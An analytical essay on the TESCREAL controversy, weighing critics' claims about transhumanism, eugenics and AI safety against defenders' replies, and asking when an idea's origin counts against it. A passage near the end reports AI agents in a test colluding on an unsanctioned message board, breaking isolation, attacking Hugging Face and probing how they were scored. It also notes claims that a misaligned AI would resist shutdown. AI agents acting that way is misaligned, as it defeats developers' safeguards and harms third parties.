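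If a donor had helped to set up the Red Cross and influenced which disasters it responded to, it would be reasonable to ask what he wanted. Funding is therefore good evidence about who shaped the AI companies and their goals, which is part of the history the critics tell, but it is poor evidence about what a particular employee believes, so the blogger seems right about Muehlhauser. The Red Cross example counts against any version of the attitude claim that relies on donors, but the goal claim doesn't depend on who paid.

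### One movement or several?

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, accuses Torres of acting as if everyone who believes one of the seven ideas believes the rest. Brennan says it is fairly common for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan is a rationalist with friends at Anthropic, so not a neutral observer, and Asterisk is close to effective altruism. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, has made the same complaint, saying he had never met a cosmist in his life, but "apparently I'm great friends with them".

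James Hughes and Eli Sennesh make a harsher charge in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They say the critics imagine a toxic bundle promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites, and that this kind of conspiracy thinking always misleads. They also think the critics have grouped together philosophies that contradict one another. Hughes and Sennesh have a stake in the dispute because they want a left-wing futurism. Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), a podcast episode with both of them, introduces Hughes as the executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Sennesh as a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University.

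"Conspiracy" seems like the wrong word, because the overlaps between these groups are mostly public record and Torres's account doesn't depend on secret plotting. The complaint about contradictory philosophies is more serious, but Brennan, who is on the defenders' side, partly supports the critics on this point.

Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who disagree about almost everything in AI policy, share premises that they rarely state. Both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will get very strange very soon, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look remarkably alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. An outsider to Silicon Valley is in the peasant's position, so a name for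 the shared premises could be useful.

More recently, Brennan has emphasized the differences more, telling Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make us immortal. That is a real disagreement, but it is hard to reconcile with the essay, in which Andreessen also expects the future to get very strange.

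Torres denies ever treating the movements as identical. In a FAQ that appeared around the same time as Brennan's essay, Torres wrote that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals, and not about AGI or longtermism, "would not count as TESCREALists". *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?* sets a stricter rule, under which only people who want to create posthumans count, though Torres notes that Gebru may see it differently. Torres attributes the quarrels among those who do count to the "narcissism of small differences", and asks readers to imagine a wall map of ideologies on which the seven look separate up close but merge into one spot from across the room.

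How broadly to group people depends on what you want to know. Yudkowsky and Andreessen have similar views on whether a posthuman future would be good, but nearly opposite views on whether governments should stop companies from building superintelligence next year. For most of the public, the second question is more urgent.

Torres's stricter rule answers the charge of treating everyone alike, but it also means the accusation no longer applies to AI safety researchers who have no wish for a posthuman future. The number of such researchers matters a lot, and nobody in this exchange has counted them. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A LessWrong commenter guessed that 5–10% of adults there are, and under 20% of tech company employees. Brennan says that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

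Brennan also complains that Torres holds people to conclusions they reject. Torres asks what could be off limits to someone who thinks that paradise is at stake. Brennan replies that longtermists treat the most extreme conclusions as paradoxes to solve, and that they talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a terrible conclusion. Some of them work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. This is a fair account of how people behave, but Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled point at which to stop, and that everyone wants to change the subject when it comes up. If there isn't one, it is reasonable to worry that some people will follow the argument all the way.

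Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. He added that few scholars have engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres answered that the idea is fairly new and increasingly used, and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and so often racist. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, Torres challenges Lazar to tell the story of the AI race without all seven ideologies.

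This challenge doesn't address Lazar's point about history. He could grant that all seven ideologies belong in the story and still say that Gebru and Torres have left out other parts of it, such as Turing's and Wiener's early warnings.

The complaint about lumping people together limits how widely the claims about lineage, attitudes and goals apply, but it doesn't refute any of them for someone like Bostrom, who fits nearly every letter of TESCREAL.

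### Does voluntary enhancement count as eugenics?

Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids". One objection is that eugenics was monstrous because the state coerced people, while transhumanists want to let people choose. Bioethicists were having this argument before Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL.

The recent debate over eugenics began with Jonathan Anomaly's *Defending eugenics* (2018). Anomaly defines eugenics as any attempt to use reproduction to produce people with traits that help them to thrive, and says that defending it doesn't commit anyone to state coercion. Robert Wilson, a philosopher who has worked with survivors of the sterilisation law that Alberta kept until 1972, replied in *Eugenics Undefended* (2019) that this definition leaves out most of what eugenicists did. He points out that 35 jurisdictions in North America passed sterilisation laws between 1900 and 1950,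 aimed at traits such as "feeblemindedness", epilepsy and criminality. In his view, eugenicists sort people by good and bad traits to improve a population, and put the welfare of individuals second.

In *Can 'eugenics' be defended?*, Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (2021) responded by citing a broad definition of eugenics, which covers any attempt to change the genetic heritage of a child or a community for the better. Under this definition, prenatal testing for Down syndrome and laws against cousin marriage are both eugenic, and anyone who thinks prenatal testing is justifiable is a eugenicist. They say that, unlike slavery, which is always wrong, eugenics includes both good and bad practices, so calling something eugenic can't replace an argument against it.

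This defence is hard to reconcile with the one in *Against TESCREALISM*, where the blogger insists that Peter Singer is not a eugenicist. Singer is one of Veit's co-authors, and by their definition he is a eugenicist, along with most people who support prenatal testing. A defender can say that transhumanism isn't eugenics because it forces nobody, or that it is eugenics and so is much of ordinary medicine, but saying both requires using "eugenics" in two different senses. Singer is also effective altruism's main philosophical inspiration, and Veit has written a paper with Bostrom and Sandberg, so neither Singer nor Veit is an outsider to the TESCREAL dispute.

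Wilson (2021), in *Eugenics offended*, rejects the broad definition. He agrees that people can use the word to shut down discussion, but says that someone can support prenatal testing without being a eugenicist, for example so that a woman can get information she wants for her own health. He also thinks the word's history matters, because it names not only a set of ideas but also a movement that did things to people. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Bioethics has Always Been Eugenic* (2021) is more hostile. Its author had argued in a 2016 book that the supposed eugenic fringe of bioethics is really its core, and took the paper by Veit and colleagues as confirmation. If that is right, transhumanists can't clear themselves by pointing out that many bioethicists agree with them.

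Cavaliere explains why the two sides talk past each other. Both condemn the old eugenics, but defenders of reproductive technologies tend to see coercion as its worst feature. Their opponents put more weight on its contempt for disabled people and minorities, and on the wish to perfect the population. Gebru and Torres are in the second group, so they can accept that enhancement would be voluntary and still object to it.

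The critics still have more to prove. Wilkinson's *“Eugenics talk” and the language of bioethics* (2008) suggests that most people would consider "the attempt to improve the human gene pool" central to eugenics, and neither an AI nor an uploaded mind has genes. Wilson's account fits better, since he thinks eugenics is fundamentally about what sorts of people there should be in future generations. But the critics would also have to show that transhumanists think some existing people are worth less than others, or want them gone.

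Torres has some evidence of this. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?* describes a former employee of xAI who wouldn't oppose an AI that killed every human if that were necessary for a worthy successor to take over. It is less clear that the same applies to Yudkowsky, whom Torres calls pro-extinctionist partly because he has said that keeping biological humans around might be unethical once posthumans exist. Brennan finds this absurd and told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is among the most "anti-death" people Brennan has ever met. Much of their disagreement is about whether a digital mind with your memories and personality would be you, which the definition of eugenics can't settle. If it would be, people could survive by being uploaded; otherwise, uploading everyone would replace them.

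The dispute over the word "eugenics" therefore matters mainly for the goal claim, and for the part of the lineage claim about what transhumanists are said to have inherited. It matters little for the attitude claim, because a racist email is racist whether or not voluntary enhancement counts as eugenics.

### Tracing the critics' own origins

Some defenders also argue from origins. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about utopia and apocalypse to early and mid-twentieth-century arguments over determinism and Christian postmillennialism, the belief that Christ will return after a long golden age. Even if this history is accurate, it gives us no more reason to reject Gebru and Torres's claims than Huxley gives us to reject transhumanism.

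Brennan does something similar. Torres has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies in intensive care. That is a good question about Torres's alternative, but Brennan then says that Torres can dismiss TESCREALists out of hand because Torres opposes economic growth. This explains Torres's hostility without answering the objections. Torres's own years in the movement don't answer them either. Torres now claims to be an "ardent apostate", which might mean inside knowledge or a grudge, but readers can check most of the evidence without deciding which.

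None of these complaints applies to the testing claim, and defenders of AI safety may not want to dispute it. Brennan writes that a misaligned AI wouldn't want us to turn it off, and anyone who believes that has a reason to doubt that engineers could test AGI well enough to call it safe.

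## When does the origin of an idea count against it?

Both sides of this dispute argue from origins when it suits them, so neither can say that origins never matter. But an idea can have a terrible origin and still be true. Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler donated his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recounts that the tobacco industry brought up this history when Western countries later considered smoking bans.

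Cases like this are why philosophers distinguish how someone came to hold a belief from what justifies it. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, traces wide agreement on this distinction back to at least 1938, and says that the genetic fallacy is traditionally understood as confusing the two. But how someone came to hold a belief is sometimes part of what justifies it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of believing that the cat is on the mat because you saw it there, close up and in good light.

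It is harder to show from a belief's origin that it is false than that it is unjustified. A magic eight-ball answers yes-or-no questions correctly about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one shows that it is unjustified but not that it is false. To infer that it is false, you would need to know that it came from what Klement calls an "anti-reliable" source, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. He thinks such sources are rare, and suggests as an example teenagers determined to disagree with their parents about everything.

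Nobody has shown that transhumanists are wrong about machines more often than chance, so we can't infer from their history that AI is safe. Their history might still give us a reason to trust them less, undercut a belief that has no other support, explain why people pursue a goal without questioning it, or help us find a bad premise that remains in their arguments. Each of these uses is legitimate under certain conditions.

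### Deciding whose warning to trust

Most people can't assess the technical arguments about AI, so they rely on what others tell them. A speaker's background then matters if it affects how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some risk is real, and a certain group would warn you with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.2 if it weren't. The chance that the risk is real and the group warns you is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. So if the group warns you, your estimate should rise to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), or about 33%.

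Now suppose you learn that the group has an apocalyptic ideology, which makes it warn with probability 0.6 even when the risk isn't real. The chance of a false alarm becomes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and your estimate should be 0.09 ÷ 0.63, or about 14%.

Because of the group's ideology, its warning raises your estimate much less than it otherwise would, but still raises it from 10% to 14%. Your estimate could fall below 10% only if the group were less likely to warn about a real risk than an unreal one. A suspect origin therefore weakens the warning but is not evidence that the risk is unreal.

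If an outsider with the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 then gives the same warning, your estimate should rise from 14% to about 43%. This increase is justified only if the outsider reached the conclusion independently, so it matters whether Hinton and Bengio formed their fears themselves or, as Gebru suggests, picked them up from people in the TESCREAL circle.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with human survival. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, replied that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" and that effective altruists had helped him publicise his exit. The story had circulated as one about an engineer who became alarmed by his own work, and his resignation is much weaker evidence of danger if he was alarmed before he started. Still, Coxon left two months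 before his equity vested, which suggests that he was sincere. Goertzel, a leading cosmist who has long wanted to build AGI, is hardly neutral either.

People also argue that because so many AI researchers are worried, there must be something to worry about. Klement calls this self-referential abduction, which means inferring that a belief is true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. Critics can fairly respond by offering a better explanation, and one candidate is selection. People who think AI is harmless have little reason to go into AI safety, so agreement within the field is weaker evidence than it looks. Kahane (2011) mentions a similar problem in philosophy in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. Philosophers mostly agree that a famous thought experiment refutes the view that only pleasure matters, but many undergraduates find it unconvincing, and few of those undergraduates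 become philosophers.

Where the attitude claim is true, it is a reason to distrust a group's silence about racial harm more than its warnings about extinction. Racism could easily make people overlook harm to those they look down on, but it wouldn't obviously make them imagine a danger to all of humanity.

Rationalists should not object to any of this. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, a LessWrong essay from 2008, Yudkowsky finds it strange to call reasoning from a belief's causes a fallacy, since those causes determine how reliable the belief is. He also advises readers to be "extremely suspicious" if they still believe the early suggestions of a source they later rejected. That is good advice for a transhumanist who admired the early eugenicists before learning what else they believed.

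The origin of an idea stops mattering once you can check the arguments for it. Klement imagines a mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem. If she was under stress or pressure to publish, she should be less confident that she got it right, but once other people have checked every line, it doesn't matter how stressed she was. Arguments about AI can only partly be checked this way. Anyone can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but some premises are forecasts, and most of us still have to decide whose judgement to trust on those.

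### Beliefs with no other support

A debunking argument is meant to show that a belief is unjustified because the process that produced it doesn't track the truth. Kahane says such an argument needs two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds the belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it has no suitable connection with the truth.

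The causal premise is hard to satisfy. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx got his views on alienation from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease did start Marx thinking about alienation, it might only have drawn his attention to something he had good reason to believe. Or he might have found good reasons later and kept the belief because of them. The debunking argument works only if the disease explains the belief so completely that good reasons played no part in it.

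The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't meet this condition. Transhumanism may well have led Bostrom and Yudkowsky to think about superintelligence, but they gave arguments that other people can examine, and Turing and Wiener had reached similar conclusions before there were any Extropians. The worry is also now common. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A poll can't show that they are right, but very few of them can have got the idea from being transhumanists.

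Debunking is more likely to work against the belief that a posthuman future would be good. Kahane points out that arguments about values eventually rest on intuition. If the intuition has a bad source, the belief may have no other support. So if some transhumanists think posthumans would be better than us only because they absorbed the eugenic idea that smarter beings are worth more, they have no good reason to keep thinking so.

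To use this argument, the critics would need to show that eugenics produced the intuition. Their evidence for the link between Huxley and the Extropians is too weak for that, and a simpler explanation for many transhumanists is that they don't want to die. Even a successful debunking wouldn't settle whether a posthuman future would be bad because, as Kahane stresses, showing that a belief is unjustified doesn't justify the opposite belief.

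He adds that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking. One of his examples comes from Peter Singer, effective altruism's main philosophical inspiration, who has suggested that people may oppose abortion and voluntary euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity dominated for two thousand years. Effective altruists who find this persuasive can't dismiss Gebru and Torres simply for arguing from an idea's origins, although they can ask for better evidence.

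### Explaining a goal that nobody questions

Some writers trace a belief's history to show people that they could have chosen differently. *Political Genealogies for Conspiracy Theories, Debunked* (Stamatiadis-Bréhier, 2025) distinguishes an epistemic genealogy, which examines whether a belief's history undermines or supports it, from what the philosopher Nader Shoaibi calls a political genealogy, which describes the social conditions that helped a belief to spread. Drawing on Amia Srinivasan's 2019 reading of Nietzsche, Shoaibi says that the real function of a genealogy is to reveal something about power and help us to "construct the world anew".

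Much of Gebru and Torres's work is best understood in this way. DAIR's page on their paper opens with the questions of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates people to build it. In *P(doom)*, an article in the student newspaper Felix, Mathur (2026) says Gebru and Torres worry that people inside these movements are too immersed in their own assumptions to see them. If that is true, learning that a small group of transhumanists promoted AGI as a goal could prompt an engineer to ask for the first time whether it is a good one.

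This works only if the ideology explains people's behaviour better than the alternatives do, or at least explains something they leave out. The obvious alternative is money. In testimony to Canadian legislators, published by Open Parliament, the AI researcher David Krueger gave several reasons why companies keep developing AI: they think somebody else will build it if they don't, they want to make a great deal of money, and some of them want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. The last reason is close to the goal claim, and it doesn't depend on any history of eugenics. But if he is right about the other two, many companies would be racing to build AGI even if nobody had heard of transhumanism.

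In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes OpenAI taking reckless risks with a hacking test because its staff saw the test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He compares this to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one of them will win a navigation contest. He thinks the staff probably used the importance of the goal to excuse their negligence, though he concedes that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may also have played a part. Even if greed explains why a company cuts corners, a belief that it is doing the most important thing in history would explain why decent people go along with it.

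Even a good explanation of where an idea came from only reopens the question of whether to accept it. Once engineers start asking whether AGI is worth building, they can't find the answer in its origins.

### Finding a bad premise that is still in use

An idea's history can also suggest which assumptions to check for. If an idea came from people who thought that some human lives were worth less than others, it makes sense to check whether today's arguments still assume this. The premise matters only if the argument needs it, which you can test by removing the premise and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

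Statistics passes this test. Francis Galton developed the idea of correlation while studying heredity, and Karl Pearson founded the journal *Annals of Eugenics*, where R. A. Fisher published the iris measurements that students still use to learn classification. All three were committed eugenicists, so the link from eugenics to statistics is far more direct than the one from Huxley to AI safety. Yet you can calculate a correlation without assuming anything about people's worth. Research on algorithmic bias, Gebru's own subject, uses statistics to measure how badly AI systems treat different groups. DAIR's page links to an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, so the critics are aware of the parallel, and they don't conclude that everyone should give up statistics.

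The critics could reply that statistics is a tool, whereas transhumanism inherited an aim. That is fair, so we also need to test whether people would still have the aim without the premise that some people are worth less than others. Someone who wants to live for 500 years could reject that premise and still want to, but someone who wants humanity to make way for a superior species would lose their main reason. So the goal claim might be true of the second person, even if it isn't true of the first.

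If the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe inherits a premise from eugenics, the most likely one is the idea that intelligence is a single quantity by which we can rank all minds. Eugenicists relied heavily on this idea, and some arguments about an intelligence explosion seem to rely on it too. If it is wrong, those arguments need to be revised. But people can describe the danger without it, by asking whether a system can break into computers, deceive its operators or run a laboratory. A system could do all of these well enough to cause a catastrophe even if no single number measures its intelligence.

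In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, criticises bad premises directly, without mentioning eugenics. He argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing and not favour any species. If AIs turned out to be able to enjoy far more wellbeing per unit of energy than people, the theory would imply that we should give them nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that describes a compromise in which AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. He also reports an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior.

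Hendrycks criticises what people believe now, so his argument would be just as good if utilitarianism had a spotless history. The argument does depend on how many people hold these beliefs and would act on them, and one researcher's estimate is weak evidence for that. Parts of the essay also rely on guilt by association. For example, Hendrycks notes that Anthropic's chief executive once shared a house with Karnofsky, but that is little reason to think he would accept human extinction.

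*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had complained about unfair stereotypes of the movement, calls this one fair. A commenter objected that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because it leads to a conclusion most people dislike, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Another noted that someone who wants happy AIs to inherit the universe still has to solve alignment, because a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals. So even people who accept the premise that Hendrycks finds dangerous have a reason to worry about AI going wrong.

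In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), also published by AI Frontiers, Williams argues that effective altruists can't be the ones to stop the AI industry because they have too many ties to AI companies and are too willing to let AI take over the future. Torres raises a similar concern about money in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), predicting that Anthropic's sale of shares will bring effective altruism billions of dollars.

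Financial ties are a good reason for distrust, but it matters which way they would push someone. Mathur describes Jaan Tallinn telling people at the United Nations that he was "completely terrified" of where the industry was heading, while holding a stake in Anthropic that could make him billions. Public fear could lead to rules that make his shares worth less, so the stake isn't an obvious reason for him to exaggerate the danger. It would be a reason to doubt him if he said Anthropic should be allowed to continue while its competitors stopped. Williams's criticism therefore counts more against effective altruists' policy advice than against their warnings.

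### Evidence that doesn't depend on who raised the alarm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. A critic might discount METR's interpretation of the agents' motives because METR grew out of the AI safety movement. But OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", had no reason to invent a break-in by its own agents.

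This is direct evidence that large numbers of AI agents can get past limits their developers thought were in place. It is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and a sceptic like Newport can blame the incident on negligent testing. Still, assessing how serious it was means looking at what the agents did and what the safeguards failed to stop, which doesn't require knowing anything about Julian Huxley.

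### Would the critics accept this argument from the Pentagon?

In September 2026, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior official there, told Fox News that a "deep-rooted ideology" lies behind the calls for AI safety, and called it "pretty dystopian". President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Forlini describes attacks on effective altruism as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit wider fears about AI before those fears lead to new laws.

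Like the weakest version of the TESCREAL argument, Michael's remark rejects a concern because of the ideology it supposedly came from. Torres wants companies to stop building AGI and the administration wants them to build AI faster, so the same kind of argument is supporting opposite policies. Anyone who finds it unconvincing from the Pentagon should find it equally unconvincing from Torres. Stamatiadis-Bréhier worries that malicious actors could hijack political genealogies, and this case shows that they could do so with few changes.

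Gebru and Torres cite documents, name the people they accuse and make claims about what those people want. Readers can check all of this. Michael could also offer a checkable argument by identifying a premise of AI safety that depends on a dystopian ideology and showing that the case for regulation fails without it.

The same standard applies to the Effective Altruism Forum post that traces the critics' ideas to Christian theology. That history might help someone find a claim about progress that Torres can defend only on religious grounds, but the author would still have to identify such a claim.

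Defenders can make the opposite mistake of treating a good reputation as proof. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, replies to the Pentagon by pointing out that GiveWell has directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to anyone who says the movement does no good, but choosing effective charities doesn't make someone right about AI. Singer also says that effective altruists were warning a decade ago that AI wouldn't necessarily do what we want, and he cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example. That argument is more relevant, because a record of being right about AI is a reason to take someone's next warning more seriously.
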